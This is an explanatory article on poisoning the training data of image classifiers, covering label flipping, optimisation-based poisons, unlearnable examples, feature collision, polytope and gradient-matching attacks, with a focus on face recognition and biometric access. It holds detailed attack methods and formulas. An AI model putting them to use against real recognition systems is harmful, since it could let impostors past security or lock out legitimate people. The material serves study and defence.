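# Data poisoning of image classifiers: gradual corruption of training images and the risk to biometric security

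## What is data poisoning, and what does an attacker need?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and an attacker poisons it by corrupting its training images or their labels. This matters for biometric security, which uses a face, fingerprint or another bodily trait to establish who someone is. A wrong identification may let a stranger through a door. Some face-recognition systems also keep learning from the images they accept, which gives an attacker more than one chance to interfere.

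*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy AI 100-2, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, either by inserting samples or by modifying existing ones. It distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly and needs no tainted images.

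### How an image classifier learns

A computer stores an image as numbers. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels takes 30,000 numbers, three per pixel. A classifier is a mathematical function that takes in those numbers and outputs a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. The scores also depend on the function's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A modern neural network has millions of them. To set them, the developer gathers images, labels each one with the answer a correct classifier should give, and runs a training program that searches for parameters that make the classifier's answers match the labels.

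The search needs a measure of failure, the loss, which is small when the answer for an image agrees with its label and large when it does not. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the whole task in one line:

f* = the f in F that minimises Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th training image, yᵢ is its label, ℓ is the loss, and F is the set of candidate functions, for instance one network under every possible setting of its parameters. For a neural network, the training program approaches the minimum in small steps. In each step, it runs the next batch of images through the network, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Training one model may take thousands of these steps.

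Every training image enters that sum, and nothing in the sum distinguishes a legitimate image from a planted one. The method also assumes that the images the classifier is later given come from the same distribution as its training images. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity, and a poisoner deliberately violates it.

Many attacks exploit an intermediate stage of the network. The early layers turn an image's pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and the last layer separates the classes using only that list. Each embedding is a point in feature space. Training arranges this space so that similar images, such as two photographs of one face in different light, lie close together even when their pixels differ considerably. The arrangement only roughly follows human judgement, so two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can also lie close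 together.

Training a whole network takes many images and a lot of computation, so developers often start from a network that someone else has trained, keep its early layers unchanged, and retrain only the last layer on a smaller collection of their own. This is the simplest form of transfer learning. Vassilev and colleagues use the broader term fine-tuning for any further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Using a small collection weakens security because each image has more influence on training. If the early layers come from a public network, an attacker can also download that network and compute a given picture's position in feature space beforehand.

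### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also cause a wrong answer without interfering with training. In an evasion attack, they alter the input to a finished model, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph, and leave the model unchanged. Researchers have studied evasion extensively, but it requires control over the picture at the moment of recognition, which an attacker sometimes lacks. "Poison Frogs", a paper by University of Maryland researchers on a poisoning attack of the same name, gives two examples. Staff at a security gate can ask people to take off hats and sunglasses, and an attacker who wants airport security to flag an unsuspecting traveller cannot alter that traveller's face. Poisoning remains possible in both situations because the attacker finishes before anyone reaches the camera.

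The drawback of data poisoning is that the attacker can't be sure it will work. They must get data into somebody else's training set, wait for a training run they do not control, and hope the result comes out as planned.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature. Class A has ten training images with a mean of 2, class B has ten with a mean of 8, and the classifier assigns each new image to the class with the nearer mean. The boundary lies halfway between the means, at 5, so an image with the value 5.5 goes to B.

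The attacker adds five images of value 8 and labels them A. The mean of A becomes (10 × 2 + 5 × 8) / 15 = 4, the boundary moves to (4 + 8) / 2 = 6, and the classifier now assigns the image at 5.5 to A. The attacker has changed neither that image nor any of the twenty original ones. This is a small example of the learning procedure described above, since the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the data. Retraining still minimises the loss, but on data that includes the attacker's mislabelled images.

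How far the boundary moves depends on the attacker's share of the images labelled A. If that share is p and all the attacker's images have the value 8, the mean of A becomes 2 + 6p and the boundary becomes 5 + 3p. The image at 5.5 changes class once p exceeds one sixth, so three poison images would have been enough against ten honest ones. Against a hundred honest images, five poison images move the boundary only to about 5.14, and the attacker needs 21. The attacker needs fewer images if their values are more extreme. Adding one image of value 20 with the label A to the original ten moves the boundary to about 5.82, but a simple check for outliers would catch it because it lies so far from the other images.

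Real networks learn their features along with the boundary, so poisoned images can distort the feature space itself. A large network can also memorise a few mislabelled images while its predictions on similar images hardly change. The arithmetic is therefore a guide to the direction of the effect, but a poor guide to its size.

### What the attacker wants

An *availability attack* aims to lower accuracy in general or on a whole class, and it doesn't matter which wrong answers the classifier gives. In the example, every genuine B image between 5 and 6 now gets the wrong label. If the attacker wanted only such errors, this would be a small availability attack.

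A *targeted attack* aims to change the classifier's answer for particular images and leave its other answers unchanged. If the attacker had cared only about the image at 5.5, the same five poison images would have made a targeted attack, and the errors on neighbouring images would have been an unwanted side effect. Usually the attacker wants the classifier to assign the chosen image to a specific class, but sometimes any wrong class is enough.

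A *backdoor* is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. On images without the trigger, the model can behave normally. The attacker has to plant the rule and later present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test data.

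*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker's objective by two sets of inputs, one on which the attacker wants errors and one on which the attacker wants the classifier to stay accurate. In an availability attack, the first set contains all inputs and the second is empty. In a targeted attack, the first set is a handful of images. An attacker can also choose a set in between, such as all images that share some attribute, so the difference between the two aims is partly a matter of degree. For biometrics, the kind of error matters more than how many inputs it affects, because an impostor gains little if a system merely fails to recognise people and instead needs it to return one particular name.

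### What the attacker controls and knows

An attacker may control the training data by adding new images, altering the pixels of images the developer already planned to use, or changing labels. A *poison image* is any image that an attacker has added or altered. An attacker may have only some of these powers. If the developer has experts label everything that arrives, the attacker can supply images but not labels, and must use images whose labels a human would accept as correct. This is called a clean-label attack. Adding an image may require no special access. The Maryland researchers mention a company that asks its employees to submit photographs for a face-recognition entry system, where any employee who complies can contribute to the training set.

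The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. In the worked example it is 5 images out of 25, or 20 percent, but the boundary moved because the attacker supplied a third of class A. Published assumptions about the rate vary widely. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives under 30 percent as the typical limit, which is generous, since it would allow almost 300,000 bad images in a collection of a million. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reports that backdoor attacks typically affect less than 10 percent of the data. It uses the term "availability attack" only for methods that alter the entire training set, a narrower usage than NIST's, so a success figure for an "availability attack" may depend on a poisoning rate of 100 percent.

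Even when an attacker controls a small share of the training examples, those examples can contain a large amount of data. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1 percent of the training messages. They filled each message with a dictionary's worth of words, and at 2 percent of the messages, one version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. Images of a fixed size limit how much an attacker can add in this way. Barreno and colleagues also cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, in general, a learner can keep its error rate below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε / (1 + ε) of the training data. For an error rate of 5 percent, that is just under 4.8 percent of the data. This limit applies to the worst case, and an actual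 attacker may need far more, or may want something much narrower than a higher overall error rate.

The attacker may also control when the corruption happens. In *static poisoning*, they corrupt the data once, before training begins. In *gradual poisoning*, they spread the corruption over successive updates to a model or to a stored record of someone's face. Continued learning lets a system adapt to real changes, but it also gives the attacker repeated opportunities to shape what the system learns. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that such gradual attacks might be hard to detect.

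Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the inside of the model, which Vassilev and colleagues, in their NIST report, define strictly to include its training data, architecture and training settings. Few real attackers would know so much, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to test systems against the worst case. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model, and at most can submit images and see its outputs. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to compute poison images, and count on those images working against the real model too. Researchers usually classify such transfer attacks as black-box, although *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, points out that they assume partial knowledge of the training data or the target model.

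### From spam filters to images

Spam filters were the first good target for poisoning, because a filter that learns from its user's mail learns partly from text that spammers write. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added about a hundred common English words to each spam message in a public test collection. The filter came to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam, and the share of messages it marked as spam that were actually spam fell from 85 to 67 percent, or from 94 to 84 percent in a version that discarded uninformative words. Stern and colleagues expected filters already trained on plenty of clean mail to shift very slowly, just as a hundred clean images hold the boundary in place better than ten. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed this and other early attacks, many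 of which were attempts at evasion, and tried one of his own on a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered, and concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable. A result from Nelson and colleagues two years later suggested that this conclusion was too optimistic.

Also in 2006, Barreno and colleagues published a taxonomy that separates "causative" attacks, which influence training, from "exploratory" attacks, which only probe a finished system. It sorts both kinds by how specific the attacker's goal is and by whether the goal concerns integrity (letting something harmful pass) or availability. NIST's current scheme still distinguishes integrity from availability. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to the same year, against software that generated signatures for computer worms,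 but by their own definition the 2004 spam-filter experiment has a better claim to be the first. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* applied poisoning to a general-purpose classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, and treated the choice of poison as an optimisation problem. This approach suits images well because pixel values, unlike words, vary almost continuously, so an attacker can compute the poison with the same step-by-step method used to train a network. The first backdoor attacks, in 2017, targeted image classifiers.

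## How can poisoned images push a classifier away from the right answer?

The simplest poisoning attack, label flipping, leaves the images unchanged and gives some of them wrong labels. An attacker who flips labels at random needs no computation and no knowledge of the model, but does limited harm, because random errors tend to cancel. The nearest-mean example had ten images per class, means of 2 and 8, and a boundary at 5. Suppose the attacker relabels one B image of value 8 as A and one A image of value 2 as B. The means become 2.6 and 7.4, and the boundary stays at 5. If the attacker instead relabels two B images of value 8 as A, so that both errors are in the same direction, the means become 3 and 8, and the boundary moves to 5.5.

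Having more classes also divides random errors among more wrong labels. If an attacker changes 20 percent of the labels in a ten-class collection to random wrong ones, each wrong label appears on only about 2 percent of a given class's images, while 80 percent keep the right label. A classifier flexible enough to follow the majority among similar images will still usually answer correctly.

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the effect of flipped labels on three simple classifiers. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. For each collection, they trained the classifiers on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. Two of the classifiers, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine,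 separate classes with flat boundaries. The third, a random forest, takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly at each share of flipped labels.

| Data and classifier | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
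| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, support vector machine | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

The flat-boundary classifiers lost about 2 to 7 percentage points, and the random forest never lost as much as one. The flat boundaries are probably more vulnerable because every mislabelled image pulls on the same boundary, whereas a stray label in a forest affects a few branches of some of the trees. The small differences in the table mean little. Khan and Abusager used a single random seed, one percentage point is only 20 test images, and the forest did better on Fashion-MNIST with 20 percent of the labels flipped than with 5 percent. (They also planted backdoors, which mostly left ordinary accuracy close to normal.)

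An attacker who knows the model can choose which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that maximise a support vector machine's error. An attacker who can also alter pixels has many more options, because each poisoned MNIST digit has 784 pixel values to adjust.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the attacker's task as two nested problems. With slightly simplified symbols, they are:

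choose D_p to maximise L(D_val, w*)

where w* = the w that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

The second line describes ordinary training. D_tr is the set of clean training images with their labels, D_p is the set of poison images with theirs, and D_tr ∪ D_p is the set the developer gets by pooling the two. w stands for all the classifier's parameters, and L(D, w) is the classifier's loss on a set D when its parameters are w. Training produces the parameters w*.

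The first line is the attacker's aim. D_val is a validation set of clean, correctly labelled images that the attacker keeps aside to measure success. If the trained model has a high loss on D_val, it will probably do badly on other ordinary images too. The poison can raise this loss only indirectly, by changing w*, so the attacker has to predict how each change in the poison will affect the developer's training.

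To improve a poison image step by step, the attacker needs to know, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the validation loss. This depends on how the validation loss changes with the model's parameters and how the trained parameters change with the pixel. The first is easy to calculate, since every training program makes the same kind of calculation, but the second is hard because the trained parameters are the result of an entire training run.

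An attacker can calculate exactly how changing a poisoned image shifts the boundary that a support vector machine draws between classes. This classifier looks for a boundary with a wide gap on either side, and only the training images at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of that edge determine where the boundary lies. As long as the same images fill those roles, changing the poisoned image slightly shifts the boundary smoothly, and a formula gives the shift. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this formula in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Their attack copies an image from one class, gives it the other class's label, and moves its pixels a small step in the direction that most increases the validation loss. It then updates the classifier and repeats these steps until the loss stops rising noticeably.

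They tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images per digit. In the individual runs they report, a single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The attack starts with a randomly chosen mislabelled image and alters it, and the finished image did considerably more damage than the mislabelled image did before it was altered. The changes were visible. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

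One image had a striking effect here, but the training set was tiny and the attacker knew all of it. The error rates also varied widely between random samples. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later ran the same attack on 1s and 7s with training sets of different sizes, always adding 3 poison images per 100 clean ones. The attack became weaker as the training set grew. A poisoning rate that ruins a classifier trained on 100 images may therefore do much less harm to one trained on thousands.

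### The cost of attacking a neural network

For a neural network, the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because it requires inverting a table with one row and one column for every parameter. The table's size grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the time to invert it grows with the cube. The small network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked had more than 450,000 parameters, so the table would have about 200 billion entries and take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. There are ways to avoid building the table, but the calculation still assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the loss, and developers normally stop earlier. The attacker would also have to retrain the network after each change to the poison.

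The back-gradient method avoids part of this problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues run a limited number of ordinary training steps, then work backwards from the final parameters. At each step they recompute the previous parameters and add up the poison image's influence on the result. They therefore don't need to store the earlier parameters, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. For the digit experiments with logistic regression, 60 steps were enough.

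They first attacked a logistic regression classifier for all ten digits, trained on 1,000 images, and averaged the results over ten random samples. The error rate almost doubled when poisoned images made up less than 6 percent of the training data. Randomly flipping labels had a much smaller effect.

The same method only slightly raised the error of a convolutional network, a type of network that detects local patterns across an image. In a small trial with three digits, the researchers added 10 poison images to 1,000 training images and repeated the test on five samples. Under the same conditions, optimised poison raised the error of logistic regression from 2 to 4.3 percent, while random flips raised it only to 2.1 percent. The trial suggested that the convolutional network was more resistant, but it used too few poison images to show how far that resistance went.

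### Attacks on particular classes

An attacker may want to damage one class and leave the rest working. To do this, Muñoz-González and colleagues filled the validation set with 8s labelled as 3s and searched for poison images that would lower the classifier's loss on those false labels. Adding up to 40 of these images to 1,000 training images raised logistic regression's error on 8s from about 20 to about 50 percent. Most of the misclassified 8s were mistaken for 3s, and accuracy on 3s fell only slightly.

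Zhao and Lao (2020) developed two attacks of this kind for neural networks in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*. One makes the network assign as many images as possible to a single "supplanter" class. The other ruins accuracy on a single "victim" class while preserving it on the rest. In both cases, the developer updates all layers of a trained network on a small new collection of images, and the attacker can choose the labels of the poison images.

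In the supplanter attack, Zhao and Lao take an image from another class, say a frog, and adjust its pixels to raise the network's score for "frog" and lower its score for the supplanter class, say "deer". They then label it "deer". Training on an image with strong frog features and few deer features should force the network to expand the region it assigns to deer. An ordinary frog image labeled "deer" has a weaker effect.

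The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 images for the update and "airplane" as the supplanter. The attack raised the test error above 50 percent and made the classifier newly label more than half of the images from other classes as "airplane". Both figures were about 25 percentage points higher than with plain label flipping.

Zhao and Lao report a more dramatic result on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The accuracy of a 50-layer network fell from 74.87 to 6.73 percent, and 85.6 percent of images from other classes moved to the supplanter. But they updated the network on a single poison image, repeated for up to 20 rounds, with no clean images to counteract it (a poisoning rate of 100 percent). The experiment shows that careless updating can ruin a good network, but not that one poison image among thousands could do so.

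The victim attack is harder because changes to one class tend to disturb the others. Zhao and Lao therefore also include correctly labelled images from the other classes, with strengthened features, to help preserve accuracy on those classes. On CIFAR-10, with half the update images poisoned, accuracy on trucks fell by 51.14 points, while no other class lost more than 5.27. Simply mislabelling the truck images among the poison lowered truck accuracy by only 8.01 points. On ImageNet, adding 100 poison images to 1,000 clean ones made the classifier newly misclassify 62 percent of the victim class, though the attack was less able to limit the effect on other classes.

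If a face-recognition system has one class per person, a victim attack could lock out one employee. A supplanter attack could make the system identify almost everyone as the same employee, which staff would notice quickly.

### How well do deep networks resist?

The early trials on neural networks used small training sets or few poison images. In a 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 collections, keeping 70 percent of the official training images for training and the rest for validation. They added 3 poison images for every 100 clean ones, or 1,260 for MNIST. At this scale, the back-gradient method took 2,153 hours, about 90 days, to attack a convolutional network and reduced its accuracy by only 0.09 points.

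A replacement method trains a second network, called a generator, to produce the poison images. The generator first learns to reproduce ordinary training images. The attack then adjusts the generator's parameters to raise the classifier's validation loss, while the classifier keeps training on the generator's output. The generator produces all the poison images together, so making more of them does not take longer. The images keep their original labels, and those aimed at neural networks look much like the originals, which makes this a clean-label attack. Against the same convolutional network, the attack took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, by 5.54 points, from 94.95 to 89.41 percent.

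These were still modest losses. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether better poison could do more, or whether there was a limit that no poison could overcome. They took up the question in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). Their new attack, gradient canceling, begins by altering a trained model's parameters directly to produce a bad model nearby. It then computes poison images that would lead ordinary training to that bad model. Training can settle there only if the pulls of all the images on the parameters balance:

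g(clean) + ε × g(poison) = 0

Here g is the average gradient of the loss at the bad model's parameters, and ε is the number of poison images per clean image. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases, so it gives the direction and strength of an image's pull on the parameters. The clean images pull the parameters away from the bad model, so the poison images must pull equally hard in the opposite direction.

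Whether a few images can do this depends on the loss. With a squared loss, an image with sufficiently extreme values can pull as hard as the attacker likes, which explains why one image of value 20 moved the nearest-mean boundary so far. The logistic loss, which is common in classifiers, limits the pull. The images that help to hold a bad model in place are those whose given labels it already predicts, and they pull very little once the model is confident about them. For a two-class linear classifier, Lu and colleagues prove that each poison image can pull with a strength of at most about 0.28, measured along the direction of the bad model's parameters. If the clean images pull with an average strength of 0.14 on the same measure, the attacker needs at least half as many poison images as clean ones to balance them and produce that particular model.

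For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues give a threshold of 1.29 poison images per clean image, or 56 percent of the combined training set, for reaching the exact bad model an attacker has chosen. This figure uses the two-class formula, which they found to be the better guide in practice. The limit they prove for ten classes is about four times lower, roughly one poison image for every three clean ones. Both thresholds apply only to reaching that exact model, and an attacker can do a lot of harm without reaching it.

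The next table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with 3 poison images per 100 clean ones. The last column shows the loss when gradient canceling is repeated with pixel values restricted to the range found in the clean images.

| Classifier | Label flips | Back-gradient | Generator | Gradient canceling | With restricted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | about 23 | 11.28 |
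| MNIST, three-layer network | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.16 | – | 5.54 | 13.73 | – |

Flipped labels barely lowered the networks' accuracy. The two MNIST networks lost only about 0.1 points each, even when Lu and colleagues added as many flipped images as there were clean ones. The networks had also appeared to resist optimised poison, in large part because the earlier attacks were weak. Adding 3 percent poison made with gradient canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by almost 14 points.

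The restricted column is more realistic because an ordinary image file cannot store a pixel brighter than white or darker than black. On MNIST, the restriction reduced the damage by about two fifths to a half. The ResNet-18 figure belongs to the same set of results as the unrestricted MNIST figures, so it may also overstate what real images could do. Adding more poison brings diminishing returns. With one poison image per clean image, ResNet-18 lost 18.33 points, not much more than with 3 per 100.

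All of these attackers knew the training data and usually the model as well. In the 2022 experiments, Lu and colleagues also tested poison computed against the wrong model. Poison made for the convolutional network worked almost as well against the three-layer network, lowering its accuracy by 1.47 points. Poison made for logistic regression lowered the two networks' accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. So how well a transfer attack works depends heavily on which substitute model the attacker picks.

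### Unlearnable examples

Some methods reportedly cause large losses of accuracy with changes too small for a person to notice, because they alter nearly every image in the training set. People usually use these methods to protect photographs they publish, adding faint noise so that any classifier trained on the copies performs poorly. Researchers call the altered images *unlearnable examples*.

The owner replaces each image xᵢ with xᵢ + σᵢ, where σᵢ is a small change to the pixels, and keeps the correct label yᵢ. In the two-level problem, the developer then minimises L(D_p, w) without the clean set D_tr, although the classifier still has to recognise ordinary images afterwards. One method chooses the changes so that the gradient of the loss on the altered images points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of a loss that rewards wrong answers. Training on the altered images then pushes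 the classifier toward mistakes.

Small changes are enough because they add up across images. In the nearest-mean example, increasing all twenty values by 1 moves the boundary from 5 to 6, while increasing a single A image by 1 moves it only to 5.05. When every image is altered, the clean images' pull drops out of the balance equation, so the poison has nothing to counteract. Someone who only adds images can never remove that pull. Even if they add as many images as the developer already has, half of the training set remains clean.

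The two kinds of attack also require different access. To alter a whole training set, an outsider would have to break into the developer's database, which Lu and colleagues consider less realistic than adding images. The owner of the photographs can alter the whole set before publishing it, if the developer has no other source. A high success rate for unlearnable examples is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who controls 3 percent of the data would succeed. It also does not guarantee protection for the owner if the developer has unaltered images of the same people or objects, because those images restore the influence of clean data that the method was designed to remove.

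## How can poisoned images steer a classifier toward a chosen answer?

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a fish for a dog. If they control the labels, they can add that photograph to the training set and label it "dog". A large network can memorise the false label and repeat it later. But if the developer has people check the labels, someone will probably notice the fish. A clean-label attacker has to get the same result with images that look like dogs.

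### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited the gap between how an image looks and where it lies in feature space. The attacker picks two images. The *target*, t, is the image they want the classifier to get wrong, here the fish. The *base*, b, comes from the class they want as the answer, here a dog. They alter the base slightly to make a poison image:

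p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the embedding of x, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The first term measures how far the poison is from the target in feature space, and the second measures how far its pixels are from those of the base. The number β sets the balance between them. A larger β reduces distortion, so the poison looks more like an untouched dog, but it may leave the poison farther from the target in feature space.

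The search starts from the base image and repeats two steps. It moves the pixels a little in the direction that most quickly reduces the feature distance, then moves them part of the way back toward the base. If λ is the size of the first step, the second moves the pixels λβ / (1 + λβ) of the way back, or one eleventh when λβ is 0.1. The attacker doesn't need the developer's training images but must know the layers that compute f, and would know them if the developer had built on a public network.

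A small example shows why training on such an image changes the answer for the target. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The last layer computes the score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ and answers "dog" when the score is positive. Ordinary dogs lie near (2, 0) and ordinary fish near (−2, 0). Training on them might give the weights (1, 0), so only z₁ affects the score. The target is an unusual fish at (−1, 2). Its score is −1, so the classifier correctly answers "fish".

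The attacker now adds a poisoned dog image at (−1, 1.9). Its score under the old weights is also −1, which misclassifies it as a fish, so training has to change the weights. The weights (1, 1) fit every training image, with ordinary dogs scoring 2, ordinary fish −2 and the poison 0.9. But the target now scores 1 and is classified as a dog. The boundary has rotated by 45 degrees without passing any ordinary image.

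Any other weights that fit the training images would also misclassify the target. Fitting the ordinary dogs requires w₁ to be positive, and fitting the poison then requires w₂ to be positive too. The target's score is always 0.1 × w₂ higher than the poison's, so it must also be positive.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on transfer learning with InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, using 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poison image. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6 percent. Accuracy on the test images fell from 99.5 percent by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57 percent of the time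 on the same task.

The perfect score is due in large part to the set-up. InceptionV3's embedding has 2,048 numbers, so the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 images. With more weights than images, training can find a boundary that puts every image on the side its label requires, even if one of them is oddly placed. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100 percent success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

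### When the whole network retrains

A single poison image failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of the classifier. They used a small version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, already trained on CIFAR-10, and tried to make it mistake an airplane for a frog. Before retraining, the poisoned frog overlapped the airplane in feature space. After retraining, the frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary between the two classes had barely shifted.

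The attacker found a pixel pattern that made the early layers give a frog an airplane's embedding. If those layers are fixed, training can fit the label "frog" only by moving the boundary. Otherwise, it can adjust the layers to correct the embedding. In the two-number example, training could move the poisoned dog's embedding from (−1, 1.9) to (2, 0) and leave the weights at (1, 0), so the target would still score −1.

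To make the poison harder to separate from the target, Shafahi and colleagues laid a faint copy of the target over each base image before altering it:

new b = γt + (1 − γ)b

With γ = 0.3, each pixel is 30 percent target and 70 percent base. The attacks also used about 50 poison images made from 50 different bases. The network would need features that distinguish the target from all 50 varied pictures, even though each contains a trace of it. In the successful attacks, training instead moved the target's embedding to the base class along with the poison.

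With 50 poison images, equal to 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attack made the network mistake a chosen bird for a dog about 60 percent of the time. When the poison images were frogs and the targets were randomly chosen airplanes, the attack succeeded 53 percent of the time. The rate rose to 70 percent for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

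In a trial on one airplane image, removing the overlay, the feature collision or the variety of bases made the attack fail. Using one base for all the poison images amounts to adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion. In adversarial training, a network trains on altered images with their correct labels and learns to ignore the alterations.

The overlay weakens the claim that these images look clean. Shafahi and colleagues say a 30 percent overlay is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, but concede that frogs overlaid with airplanes do not always look clean. They suggest instead placing the target in a scene where it would naturally appear. For example, an attacker who wants a system to mistake Bob for Alice could add Bob to group photographs that include Alice.

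### Surrounding the target

Feature collision tries to put each poison image almost exactly where the target is. The convex polytope attack, published in 2019, spreads several poison images around the target instead. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, describe it as the search for poison images p₁, p₂, … and weights c₁, c₂, … that minimise

‖f(t) − Σⱼ cⱼ f(pⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

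The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the poison embeddings. No pixel may differ from the base image by more than a fixed amount. If the attack brings the formula to zero, the target's embedding lies inside the region that the poison embeddings enclose.

This works because the last layer's score is linear. If the target's embedding is a weighted average of the poison embeddings, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. Once training gives all the poison images positive scores, the target's score must be positive too. In the earlier example, the attacker could use poisoned dogs at (0, 2) and (−2, 2). Neither is close to the target, but their average is (−1, 2), which is exactly where the target lies.

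The guarantee weakens if the developer's network places the images differently than the attacker's network does, because the target may fall outside the region. A later version, Bullseye Polytope, aims to put the target in the middle of the region, which leaves more room for error. It is also much faster, taking 100 seconds per attack on a graphics card in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared with more than an hour for the original method.

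Guo and Liu's *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* describes an attack designed to need no knowledge of the developer's network. The attacker takes a public network for a similar task and trains it to give the target the wrong label. The attacker then makes a poison image that looks like the base and that this corrupted network confidently puts in the base class. The image's embedding in the original public network must also be close to the target's and far from the base's. The corrupted network should then be recognising features of the target in the image, and training on the image should lead the developer's network to associate those features with the base class too.

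Guo and Liu report success rates close to 100 percent, even with a public network weaker than the one under attack. Their reasoning depends on the two networks extracting similar features, an assumption they support with experiments but do not prove. The attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested did much worse against unfamiliar networks.

### Gradient matching

Feature collision and the polytope attacks both work best when the embedding stays fixed. If the developer trains a network from scratch, the attacker has no embedding to aim at in advance. The attacker could return to the nested optimisation problem from the previous section, this time minimising the loss for the target with the attacker's chosen label after training on the poisoned data. But this would take as much computation as before.

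Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, gets around this by making the poison imitate the effect of a mislabelled target on training. Suppose training takes a step of size η on the poison images, and their gradient is g_p. The parameters change by −η × g_p. Let g_t be the gradient the network would get from the target image with the attacker's label. For a small step, the change in the loss on that mislabelled target is approximately

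change in loss ≈ −η (g_t · g_p)

The dot product g_t · g_p is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Each step on the poison then makes the network a little more likely to give the target the attacker's label, although the target itself is not in the training set. The attack adjusts the poison pixels to minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The cosine distance between the gradients is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The poison images keep their correct labels, and a limit on the pixel changes keeps them looking normal.

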